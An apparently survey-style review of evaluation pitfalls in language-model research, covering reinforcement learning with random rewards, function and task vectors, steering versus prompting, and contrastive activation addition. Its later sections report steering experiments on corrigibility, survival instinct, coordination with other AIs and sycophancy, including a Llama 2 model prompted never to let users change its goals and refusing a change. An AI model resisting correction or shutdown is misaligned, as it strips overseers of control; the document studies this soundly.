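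*A Sober Look* reports an even lower score for this model, 3.3% on MATH-500, so a standardised harness can also badly underestimate a base model. The instruction-tuned version scored 57.5%. Zhao and colleagues' 3B model is a less extreme case. Its score rose from 67.3% to 79.2% on GSM8K and from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH-500. Both gains were slightly smaller than those of the same model trained with correct answers.

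### The standardised re-evaluation

Hochlehnert and colleagues first measured how much scores vary when the model stays the same, running nine reasoning models with 20 random seeds each. The seed determines which tokens the software samples. They report standard deviations across seeds of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on two small competition tests, AIME 2024 (30 questions) and AMC 2023 (40 questions). One more correct answer adds 3.3 points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC. Changing the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing the computer cluster moved one model's AIME score by 8.

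For the main comparison, they used one evaluation harness, one type of hardware, a parser that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and settings tuned for each model. They averaged ten seeds for the small tests and three for the others. On MATH-500, reinforcement learning with correct answers had a large effect on most of Qwen's base models:

| Base model | Before (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | Qwen's instruction-tuned version (%) |
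|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3 | 76.5 to 79.4 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 51.7 | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6 | 77.9 to 83.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.3 | 12.0 | 57.5 |

The audit shows that some papers measured gains from under-reported starting scores. Even correcting those papers perfectly would leave these results intact, so the audit gives no reason to think that reinforcement learning in general fails to improve models. The position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reaches a similar view after its own matched comparisons, accepting that progress is real but arguing that evaluation faults and leaked test questions often exaggerate it.

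Results were much weaker for models that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning. That model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Three versions called Open-RS, whose developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several tests, scored between 28.9% and 31.3%, differences well within the noise. DeepScaleR was the only retrained version that improved robustly. It scored 37.0% on AIME 2024 and raised the AIME 2025 score from 22.3% to 30.3%.

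Hochlehnert and colleagues summarize their findings in a caption as "RL-trained methods do not yield meaningful performance gains". This fits most of the DeepSeek-based models but contradicts the results for Qwen's base models, which they call statistically significant. Their stronger argument is that Qwen's ordinary instruction tuning usually matched or beat RL. The gains on AIME 2024 also often failed to carry over to AIME 2025. One version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 20.7% to 28.0% on AIME 2024 but only from 8.7% to 8.8% on AIME 2025.

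### How a random reward can raise a score

A coin flip contains no information about the answers, so any reliable gain must come from the model or the algorithm. Shao and colleagues trace the gain to a limit in GRPO called *clipping*. In each update, the algorithm stops pushing a token's probability up once it exceeds 1 + ε times its old value, and stops pushing it down once it falls below 1 − ε times that value.

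Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token has a probability of 0.9. Clipping sets an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so it never stops the upward pushes. It stops the downward pushes at 0.72. Random rewards push equally often in both directions, but clipping removes some of the downward pushes, so the token tends to become more likely. Training therefore strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the gains were no longer reliable, and scores rose or fell by chance across seeds. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw the same bias in a toy problem with two equally good choices. GRPO drifted towards the choice that was more likely at the start, while a simpler algorithm behaved as expected.

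Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, without running it. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. Starting the untrained model's response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, but the same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. This difference helps explain why random rewards often fail outside the Qwen family.

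Code may help partly because it keeps the model from repeating itself. Shao and colleagues noticed that responses with code often avoid repetition, and a reward only for avoiding repetition also improved both Qwen mathematics models. It is therefore hard to tell how much code helps beyond letting the model finish its answer.

Random rewards may also bring out memorised answers. In one example from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B was given the first 40% of a MATH-500 problem, completed the question word for word and then solved it. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards other than the one for correct answers, its score on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, changed by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This is consistent with memorisation on the older tests, but AIME 2025 is also much harder than MATH-500. To look for the mechanism inside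 the model, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) treats questions as leaked if the model answered them wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. That could easily misclassify questions whose first answers were unreadable or stuck in a loop.

Shao and colleagues have moved closer to the auditors' interpretation. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they warn that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements", though they still report the gain as 21.4 points.

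### When the surprising results hold

In the ICLR paper *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several of the surprising claims on different models and kinds of task. They first measured each model's strength before training using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. Training on one example or with inaccurate rewards worked mainly where the model was already strong. On harder tasks, these methods taught the models little, while standard reinforcement learning with correct rewards still worked.

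This fits the controls in the audited papers. A model that can often solve a problem but loops, or reasons badly under a particular prompt, can improve a lot from almost any training that makes its successful responses more common. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology. One mathematics problem can teach a model very little chemistry, so this transfer is easier to explain if the training makes existing skills more reliable.

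## Steering compared with a model that was never told the task

A baseline can be close to zero even when the template suits the model and the parser works, because the prompt doesn't indicate the task. Suppose the whole prompt is "good:" and the scoring code accepts only the opposite, "bad". The model might reasonably continue with a definition, a synonym or a list of good things, and all of these would be marked wrong.

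Prompts usually convey a task such as giving antonyms through worked examples. After "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:", a capable model answers "bad". In an illustration, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) extracts a vector from prompts like this one and adds it to the model's activations while the model reads the bare prompt "good:". The model again answers "bad". If the comparison is with the bare prompt (an uninstructed baseline), the whole score is attributed to the vector, even though the vector may have added nothing over the prompt with examples (an instructed baseline).

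### Vectors made from worked examples

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, build their vectors from attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. To find the heads that matter, they gave the model examples with shuffled answers, such as "hot: slow, fast: cold". They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, they kept the ten heads with the largest average effect across tasks. The *function vector* for a task t is the sum

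v_t = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₁₀

where each ā is one head's average output at the last token of correct prompts for that task. They added v_t to the hidden state of the last token, about a third of the way through the layers.

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) extracts a *task vector* without searching for attention heads. The method runs the model on examples followed by a dummy question, such as "Plum →", and saves the whole hidden state at the arrow in one layer as the task vector. It then replaces the arrow's hidden state with this vector in a new prompt that has no examples.

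Todd and colleagues report these averages over six simple tasks, including antonyms, plurals and capital cities:

| Model | Bare prompt (%) | Shuffled examples (%) | Bare prompt with vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5 | 39.1 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7 | 32.5 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2 | 52.3 | 83.8 |

Todd and colleagues kept only the questions that each model answered correctly after ten examples, so the instructed baseline is 100% by construction and isn't in the table. GPT-J's score with the vector is ten times its score on the bare prompt, but a little over half its score with the ten examples.

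The shuffled examples show the layout and the kind of word wanted but pair the words wrongly, and they still raise the scores by 26 to 44 points. Much of what the bare prompt lacks is a hint about what sort of answer to give.

In ordinary sentences, the antonym baseline was even lower. Across five sentence templates, GPT-J produced the antonym 0% to 2.7% of the time without the vector and 46% to 68% of the time with it. One template was "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", where only an antonym scored a point even though the correct completion is a synonym. The rise from 2.4% to 52.7% on this template shows that the vector strongly affects behaviour, but the 2.4% doesn't measure whether GPT-J knows antonyms.

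Even a bare prompt can contain a clue about the task. Hendel and colleagues report that GPT-J scored 43% on antonyms when given only a word and an arrow, 68% with the task vector and 78% with examples. Their other models scored between 19% and 37% on antonyms with the bare prompt. In Todd and colleagues' tests, GPT-J averaged 5.5% with a bare prompt over six tasks, including antonyms, so it can't have scored above 33% on antonyms. The word lists differ, but the arrow Hendel and colleagues put after a word like "happy" may also suggest an opposite more strongly than Todd and colleagues' colon does.

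Even so, the vectors are not an artefact like the push towards "contradiction" that Yuan and Vlachos found in Llama. The right antonym is different for every word, so a constant preference for one answer would almost always fail. Todd and colleagues also built a substitute vector that promoted the same 100 top words as the antonym vector, but it scored 4.8%, against 48.2% for the original. The original vector evidently makes the model apply an ability it already has.

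A vector sometimes works better than examples in the prompt. Todd and colleagues added and subtracted vectors for simple tasks to make vectors for combined tasks, such as naming the capital of the last country in a list. On GPT-J, the vector for that task scored 60%, while prompting with ten examples scored 32%. Combined vectors did better than the examples on three of eight such tasks and worse on the other five, often by a wide margin.

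The number of examples in the comparison prompt also matters. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that an inserted task vector works like a single representative example. If so, the closest comparison would be a one-example prompt. The comparison prompt could also be a written instruction. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), function vectors taken from instructions raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, mostly through different attention heads from those that examples use.

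### Thirty-six models against five examples

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested function vectors and task vectors, along with the decoding method DoLa, on far more models than the original papers had. For the vectors they used up to 36 models from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and 11 tasks: antonyms, past tenses, capitals and eight kinds of translation. They divided each steered score by the same model's score with five examples:

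recovery = best steered accuracy / accuracy with five examples

The table gives the share of model-task pairs that reached each level of recovery.

| Method | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

With default settings, function vectors came within a tenth of the five-example score in only a fifth of the pairs. The search raised this to 52%. It covered eight numbers of heads, eight strengths and every layer, or 2,048 combinations for a model with 32 layers. Each function-vector score is based on only 50 words, so the standard error at 80% accuracy is almost 6 points. Da Silva and colleagues seem to have chosen the best combination on the same words they scored, which would make 52% too high. They also built the function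 vectors from ten examples but compared them with the five-example score, which gives steering another small advantage.

Even after this search, nearly a quarter of the pairs didn't reach half of the five-example score. Translation from English was especially poor. For Mistral-7B v0.3 on capital cities, the vector only began to work with 128 heads and kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model, which is hard to reconcile with a mechanism located in a few heads. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architectures but found no clear pattern. Outside their sample, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) also reports no success yet in using function vectors without examples on Gemma 3.

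Reporting only the improvement over a bare prompt could make many of these failures look like successes. If a model scores 5% on the bare prompt, 35% with the vector and 80% with examples, steering raises the score sevenfold but provides less than half the gain that examples do.

### Simply asking for the format

The usual alternative to steering a chat model is to give it an instruction. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) uses a version of IFEval, a test in which a program checks whether a response obeys a formatting rule, such as having a certain number of sections. An unsteered model that isn't given the rule can obey it only by accident.

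Their own method learns from responses that the model wrote when it did have the instruction. It adds a vector z to the hidden state h with a strength that depends on the token:

h ← h + α · ReLU(w·h + b) · z

Here w and b are learned, and ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the vector can act strongly on some tokens and leave others alone. These are the percentages of responses that obeyed the rule, with steering in one layer:

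| Model | Neither | Steering | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 11.9 | 62.8 | 72.5 | 89.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.6 | 54.9 | 66.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.8 | 62.7 | 61.8 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.4 | 66.1 | 85.7 | 93.1 |

Steering scores 44 to 56 points higher than the uninstructed baseline in the first column, but lower than giving the instruction on three of the four models. Heyman and Vandeputte reran an older steering method, which raised Gemma-2-2B from 10.6% to 39.1%. That is almost four times the uninstructed baseline, but 28 points below the score with the instruction.

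The comparison is slightly unfair to steering, because five of the twelve types of rule contain a detail, such as the number of sections, and a single vector per type can't represent that detail. Without those types, this version beat the instruction on two of the four models.

The last column is the best evidence that steering adds something. Combining steering with the instruction beats the instruction alone by 7 to 24 points, though coherence falls by up to 6 points on a 100-point scale. An instruction that repeated or emphasised the rule would be another useful control, since the steered model in effect gets the same request twice.

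### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, made the instructed comparison on a much larger scale. AxBench measures whether a method can make Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary requests. A language-model judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for relevance to the request (r) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

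score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

If any of the three is zero, so is the score. A good answer that never mentions the bridge gets zero, so an unsteered model would score almost nothing and nearly any method would look like an improvement. AxBench instead compares methods with a prompt that another language model wrote for each concept. The scores are averages over 500 concepts in each of four settings (two layers in each of two models), except for full fine-tuning, which covers only 20 concepts on the smaller model.

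| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained changes to activations) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits hidden states into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Its low score is partly due to poor automatic descriptions of these features. The concepts came from those descriptions, so if a description is wrong, steering with that feature will produce the wrong concept.

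Prompting improved with model size, from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1 stayed between 0.5 and 0.6. Newer steering methods have caught up with prompting, although these earlier results suggested that steering would fall further behind as models got better at following instructions. On the layer-20 tests, the best version from Heyman and Vandeputte, which steers every layer, scored 0.871 against 0.731 for the prompt on the smaller model and 1.120 against 1.075 on the larger. However, the steered answers on the smaller model were noticeably less relevant to the request.

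### A baseline that was told not to reason

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, steer models to reason step by step. They look for sparse autoencoder features that are more active after a prompt that asks for reasoning than after one that asks for a direct answer. They then strengthen between one and ten of these features while the model produces its first token, and leave the rest of the answer alone. These are their accuracies on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K:

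| Model | Direct prompt (%) | Direct prompt, steered (%) | Reasoning prompt (%) | Reasoning prompt, steered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9 | 60.6 | 59.7 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 62.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 82.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 92.8 |

The direct prompt ends with "Give me the answer directly without explanations." For Qwen, it also forbids reasoning and switches off the model's thinking mode. The first column therefore measures models that were told not to write out the reasoning that steering triggers. Llama-3.1-8B scores 48.8 points higher with steering than with this prompt, but 6 points lower than with an ordinary request for reasoning. A prompt containing only the question would be a useful third baseline, since many chat models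 explain their arithmetic without being asked.

One advantage of steering here is that Llama-3.1-8B kept most of the accuracy with answers about a third as long, averaging 83 tokens when steered and 234 after the reasoning prompt. But Gemma-3-4B's answers were longer with steering than with the reasoning prompt.

The change may simply be a different first word. In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, the most probable first tokens were numbers and symbols without steering, and "Let" with it. Sinii et al. recovered most of one vector's gain by adding "To" to the prompt. The equivalent test here would be to start the unsteered answer with "Let". However, He et al. show that the feature responds to more than wording. It activated less when they prompted the model to use "First", "Next" and "Therefore" without any calculation than when they used the direct prompt.

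The instructed baseline can also be broken. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, five of the six models scored below the 25% chance level with the reasoning prompt. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 41.9% with the direct prompt to 19.7%. A 512-token limit seems to have cut many answers off, since the 70B model's answers averaged 495 tokens and the two Qwen models' averaged 508 and 510 with very little variation. He and colleagues conclude instead that GPQA depends little on step-by-step reasoning. They also tested a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens, and its accuracy on GPQA rose from 34.3% with the direct prompt to 41.4% with steering and 42.9% with the reasoning prompt.

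The same limit may explain why steering matches the reasoning prompt so closely for Qwen on GSM8K. Qwen3-4B scored only 61.1% with its thinking mode on, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored about 85% in Hu and colleagues' audit once the parser could read its answers. The limit also weakens a test in which He and colleagues suppressed 25 of Qwen3-4B's features. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1% while the outputs stayed long, which they take as evidence of damaged reasoning. However, the average length rose from 421 to 479 tokens, so more of the answers may have been unfinished. Their results on logic puzzles are better evidence, because accuracy fell from 98.8% to 62.8% while the answers became shorter.

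### When the uninstructed baseline is the right one

Todd and colleagues wanted to find out how a model represents a task it has inferred from examples. Like the other original papers on function and task vectors, theirs didn't offer the vectors as a replacement for prompts. To test whether a vector carries the task, they had to remove every other source of the task from the prompt. If the examples stayed in, a good score could come from the examples or the vector. A baseline near zero is useful here because it shows that the prompt alone doesn't reveal the task.

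Hendel and colleagues describe their vector as a compressed set of examples. Testing that claim requires both a bare prompt, to see what the model does without the examples, and a full prompt, to see how much the compression lost. They report both baselines. On average, their vectors kept 80% to 90% of the accuracy reached with examples, while the bare prompt reached 10% to 20%.

They also ran an experiment with a fully instructed baseline, giving LLaMA examples of one task and inserting the vector for another. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model wrote the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, the model performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. An uninformative prompt can't explain these results, since the examples clearly demonstrated a different task.

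He et al. can make a similar defence. They ask whether a reasoning prompt is the only way to start step-by-step reasoning, and overriding an instruction not to reason is a demanding test of that. That defence does not justify presenting the same gain as an improvement in arithmetic, or as a reason to prefer steering to a prompt.

### Every condition on the same items

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, show what a fuller comparison looks like. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B passages that contradicted facts it had memorised, and counted how often it answered from the passage alone. Their steering vector is the average hidden state when the model follows the passage minus the average when it follows its memory. All of these scores come from the same 137 items:

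| Condition | Answers that follow the passage (%) |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 46.7 |
| Random vectors of the same length | about 45.3 |
| Prompt asking the model to follow the passage | 55.5 |
| Steering | 56.9 |
| Prompt and steering | 60.6 |
| Further training on preferred and rejected answers | 75.9 |

The results with random vectors rule out that any disturbance of this size would help. Steering improved 14 answers and worsened none, which would happen by chance about once in 8,000 attempts if gains and losses were equally likely. But steering beat the prompt by only two items, and adding it to the prompt produced no statistically significant gain (p = 0.118). The first and fourth rows alone show that the vector works, but not that a sentence in the prompt works about as well. Gupta and Gupta therefore use steering to test what causes the behaviour and don't propose it as a substitute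 for training.

They also fixed the set of 137 items before steering, because their usual measure counts only answers that clearly follow either the passage or memory, and an intervention can change which answers qualify. In their audit, such changes had distorted one estimated effect by a factor of four.

Their scoring still relies on matching words. It agreed less well with a language-model judge on outputs produced under an intervention (0.58) than on outputs from trained models (0.73), because outputs under intervention often mention a possible answer without giving it as the answer.

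## Steering measured on A/B questions and in free text

AxBench scores whole answers, but much of the research on steering measures only which of two letters a model is more likely to output. Letter scores can mislead because a vector may change the letter without changing the written answer, or change the written answer while barely affecting the letter score.

### Building a vector from pairs of answers

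Many of these studies use *contrastive activation addition* (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, developed on Llama 2's chat models. It starts from questions with two options, one of which shows the behaviour. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example about short-sightedness, where the model can have 100 dollars after a week (A) or 10 dollars now (B). Researchers make two copies of the prompt, one ending in "Answer: (B" and the other in "Answer: (A". They run the model on both, record the hidden state at the letter in one layer, and subtract one state from the other. The steering vector is the average difference over n questions:

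v = (1/n) · Σ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ⁺ is the letter of the option that shows the behaviour, and yᵢ⁻ is the other letter. When the model answers a new question, the software adds a multiple of v to the hidden state at every token after the user's prompt.

Panickssery and colleagues built vectors for seven behaviours, using 290 to 1,000 questions for each. The behaviours include sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting correction or changes by people). Each question gives a pair of prompts that differ only in the answer letter, a single token, so subtracting their activations cancels most of what is irrelevant to the choice. The activations at the letter also reflect some of the option's content. When Llama 2 continued from a letter, it typically justified that option, even one it would normally disagree with.

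However, the hidden state also contains the letter itself. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate the states by letter, while separation by behaviour emerged only about a third of the way through the layers. To see how a preference for a letter could enter the vector, suppose that each pair's difference is b + ℓ when A shows the behaviour and b − ℓ when B does. The behaviour contributes b, and ℓ is the difference between having answered A and having answered B. If A shows the behaviour in a share q of the questions, then

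v = b + (2q − 1)ℓ

ℓ cancels if the letters are exactly balanced and ℓ is the same for every question. With A in 60% of the questions, a fifth of ℓ remains in the vector.

### What the logit difference can miss

The usual measure of success is the *logit difference* between the two letters:

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

Panickssery and colleagues report the equivalent probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which ignores every token except the two letters.

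In an invented example, a chat model must say whether it consents to being changed, and A is the corrigible answer. The model is about to write a sentence, so its logits are 9 for "I", 5 for "B" and 1 for "A". The logit difference is −4, which gives A a probability of 2%. A steering vector then raises the logit for "A" to 6. The difference is now +1 and the reported probability is 73%, but "I" is still far ahead, and the model may still write "I'm afraid I can't agree to that." Even in a model that does answer by letter, a smaller rise from −4 to −1 would leave B in front. (Unsteered models can also prefer one letter and write another answer, as the Llama 2 results on MMLU showed.)

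In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) report a real case where steering changed the probabilities but not the text. They steered Llama 2 7B towards short-sightedness, under a system prompt that told it to be farsighted, and asked whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. The steered model chose to wait. But at the word that settled the choice, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 39%, and words for the short-term option added up to about 56%. Without steering, none of the ten most probable words referred to the short-term option. The vector therefore had a large effect that by chance did not show in the one sampled answer, but sampling a few dozen answers would have revealed it.

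### The corrigible letter and the uncooperative answer

In the best-known example from Pres and colleagues, by contrast, the steered model agreed to a change only when given lettered options. They applied the corrigibility vector to Llama 2 7B, with a system prompt instructing it to "never allow your human user to change you or your goals", and asked it to authorise a more formal tone. It chose "(A) Yes, I authorize this change." when given lettered options, but without them it replied that it could not change its tone "without proper authorization".

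They concluded that a reliable evaluation should test open-ended answers in a context like the intended use, account for the probabilities behind the sampled text, allow comparisons between different behaviours, and compare the steered model with an informative baseline.

These requirements are sensible, but the example is weak evidence because it rests on one sampled answer per format. Panickssery and colleagues had printed a steered answer to the same open question, from the same model with the same layer and strength, in which the model authorises the change. The most obvious difference is that they mention no hostile system prompt for that example. The vector could evidently affect free text, but not reliably enough to override that prompt.

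For a broader test, Pres and colleagues took 50 open questions per behaviour and had GPT-4 write one answer that showed the behaviour and one that opposed it. They then measured how steering changed the likelihood of both, on a rescaled log scale. On the quarter of answers where the unsteered model's preference was weakest, the corrigibility vector lowered the likelihood of the matching answers by 0.01 and of the opposing ones by 0.04, widening the gap by only 0.03. Across three quarters of the answers, it did not widen the gap at all. An older method that steers selected attention heads towards truthfulness widened its gap by 0.16. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that Llama 2 might never write anything like GPT-4's answers, so the test only partly meets the first of their own requirements.

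### Seven behaviours scored both ways

The original CAA paper has better evidence on how steering's effect on A/B answers relates to its effect on free text. Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B on 50 held-out questions per behaviour, and separately had GPT-4 rate free-text answers from 0 to 10 for the same behaviours. The table compares no steering with adding the vector once.

| Behaviour | Letter, unsteered (%) | Letter, steered (%) | Text, unsteered (0–10) | Text, steered (0–10) |
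|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 30 | 75 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 64 | 91 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 81 | 90 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Survival instinct | 34 | 62 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Refusal | 74 | 89 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
| Myopia | 75 | 73 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Sycophancy | 69 | 62 | 0.58 | 1.26 |

(The label "survival instinct" is back to front. GPT-4's instructions were to give 10 to an answer that accepts being switched off.)

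The free-text rating rose for six of the seven behaviours, so vectors made from answer letters often transfer to written answers. The exception is refusal. Adding or subtracting that vector moved the probability of the refusal letter between 42% and 89%, while the text rating stayed between 4.60 and 4.62. Further training towards refusal raised the rating to 5.34, so it had room to rise. Myopia had the largest gain in free text but a slight fall in the letter score. Someone who picked vectors by adding each one once and checking the letter scores would have kept the refusal vector and rejected the myopia vector.

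The letter scores are also a poor guide to how large the effect on text will be. Across the seven behaviours, the rank correlation between the change in letter probability and the change in text rating is zero. Seven behaviours are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and with 50 questions and no error bars, small changes such as the one for hallucination could be noise. Panickssery and colleagues also chose the layer by its effect on the letters, and a different layer might work best for free text.

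### Vectors that work better when the answer is B

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual questions instead of averages. They applied CAA to 40 datasets with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the logit differences. They call the slope *steerability*. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the intended answer.

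Every dataset contained questions with negative slopes, and in several datasets they made up almost half the questions. An average doesn't show this, because a strong effect on half the questions can outweigh a weaker opposite effect on the rest.

Part of the variation came from the labels. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter, and which of "Yes" and "No", went with the behaviour, so no label should have had an advantage. Yet many vectors worked better when the intended answer had a particular label. Steering was more effective on one corrigibility dataset when the intended answer was B, and on a self-awareness dataset when it was A. Steering towards "Yes" was generally easier than towards "No". The labels explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

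A small calculation shows how a label effect can produce both the positive average and the reversals. Suppose a vector adds β to the logit difference because of the behaviour, and also raises B by γ relative to A on every question. Then

change in m = β + γ if B is the intended answer, and β − γ if A is

With β = 0.5 and γ = 1, each question moves by +1.5 or −0.5. The average change is +0.5, but half the questions move the wrong way. This can happen even with balanced training data, which removes ℓ from the average, because the remaining direction b may itself raise the logit for B in later layers.

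Tan and colleagues point out that the usual correction for label bias can't help here, because it subtracts a constant c from the logit difference, and c cancels in (m′ − c) − (m − c) = m′ − m. The effect is milder than the override of the final label that Yuan and Vlachos found, since these vectors still respond to the behaviour on average.

The vectors were also tested under new instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked in the original setting tended to work in the new ones, though less well on average, especially for Qwen. Transfer was better where the unsteered model already behaved similarly in both settings. This is a problem for steering, which is usually meant to produce behaviour the model doesn't already show. All of these tests used lettered or yes-or-no answers, so they measure transfer between instructions, not transfer to free text.

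### Seven ways to write the training prompts

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better training prompts produce more reliable vectors. It used Llama 2 7B and 36 datasets of the same kind, with 250 training questions and 500 test questions each. The prompts combined up to three elements: the answer letter at the end, an instruction encouraging or discouraging the behaviour, and five worked examples that did the same. At least one element is needed to distinguish the two prompts in a pair, which gives seven combinations.

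All seven prompt types raised the average logit difference, and none was clearly best. About a third of the test questions still moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Braun's thesis, which covers the same experiments in more detail, reports 29% to 43% depending on the prompt type. On the six most steerable datasets, the average logit difference rose by 2.12 to 3.15, which multiplies the odds of the intended answer by about 8 to 23, but between 9.5% and 22.5% of questions still moved the wrong way. On the six least steerable datasets, around half of the questions moved the wrong way, and some prompt types lowered the average logit difference.

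These shares count every fall in the logit difference, however small. Many falls may be too small to change an answer, so steering can move a third of questions the wrong way without changing a third of the answers.

The seven vectors for a dataset often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Braun's explanation is that the model is about to write "A" or "B" at the end of a prompt without the letter, but the closing bracket at the end of a prompt with it. The vectors still tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. They agreed much less on individual questions, where vectors from prompts with five examples correlated negatively with many of the others. How researchers write the training prompt therefore partly determines which questions move the wrong way.

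Braun and colleagues could predict which datasets would be steerable from how closely the differences for individual pairs agreed with their average. They take low agreement as a sign that no single direction represents the behaviour, but the answer letters could also cause it. Suppose the difference is b + ℓ in half the pairs and b − ℓ in the other half, where b comes from the behaviour and ℓ from the letters. If ℓ is three times as long as b and at right angles to it, each difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with the average, even though b is identical in every pair. Measuring agreement separately for pairs where A shows the behaviour and pairs where B does would help to decide between the two explanations.

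Braun's results with instructions fit the idea that letters add noise. When the prompts had an instruction and no letter, a vector from only ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the vector from all the data on most datasets. But these vectors steered no more reliably. Repeating the same instruction in every pair would make the pairs' differences similar even if the vector mostly represented the instruction. Because every test question required a label, the study can't show whether any of the seven prompt types is better for free text.

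### A list of actions in another format

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tested a change of format in a more realistic task. Their agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, browsed live websites and had to choose each action from a list. In 32.6% of 2,071 steps, it made up an action that wasn't on the list, often a click on a search box that the page didn't have. They trained a classifier to recognise these steps from the hidden state. Like CAA, their steering method adds a fixed vector in one layer, but it uses the direction the classifier learned.

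When the actions were listed in JSON, steering fixed 85.4% of the invented actions and broke 7.0% of the valid ones. Aghzal and colleagues ran the same tasks with the actions in a numbered list. The same vector at the same strength fixed 58.1%, a drop of 27 points, and still broke 7.0%. At two lower strengths, changing the format reduced the fix rate by 25 and 34 points. The direction evidently encoded something about JSON as well as about invented actions.

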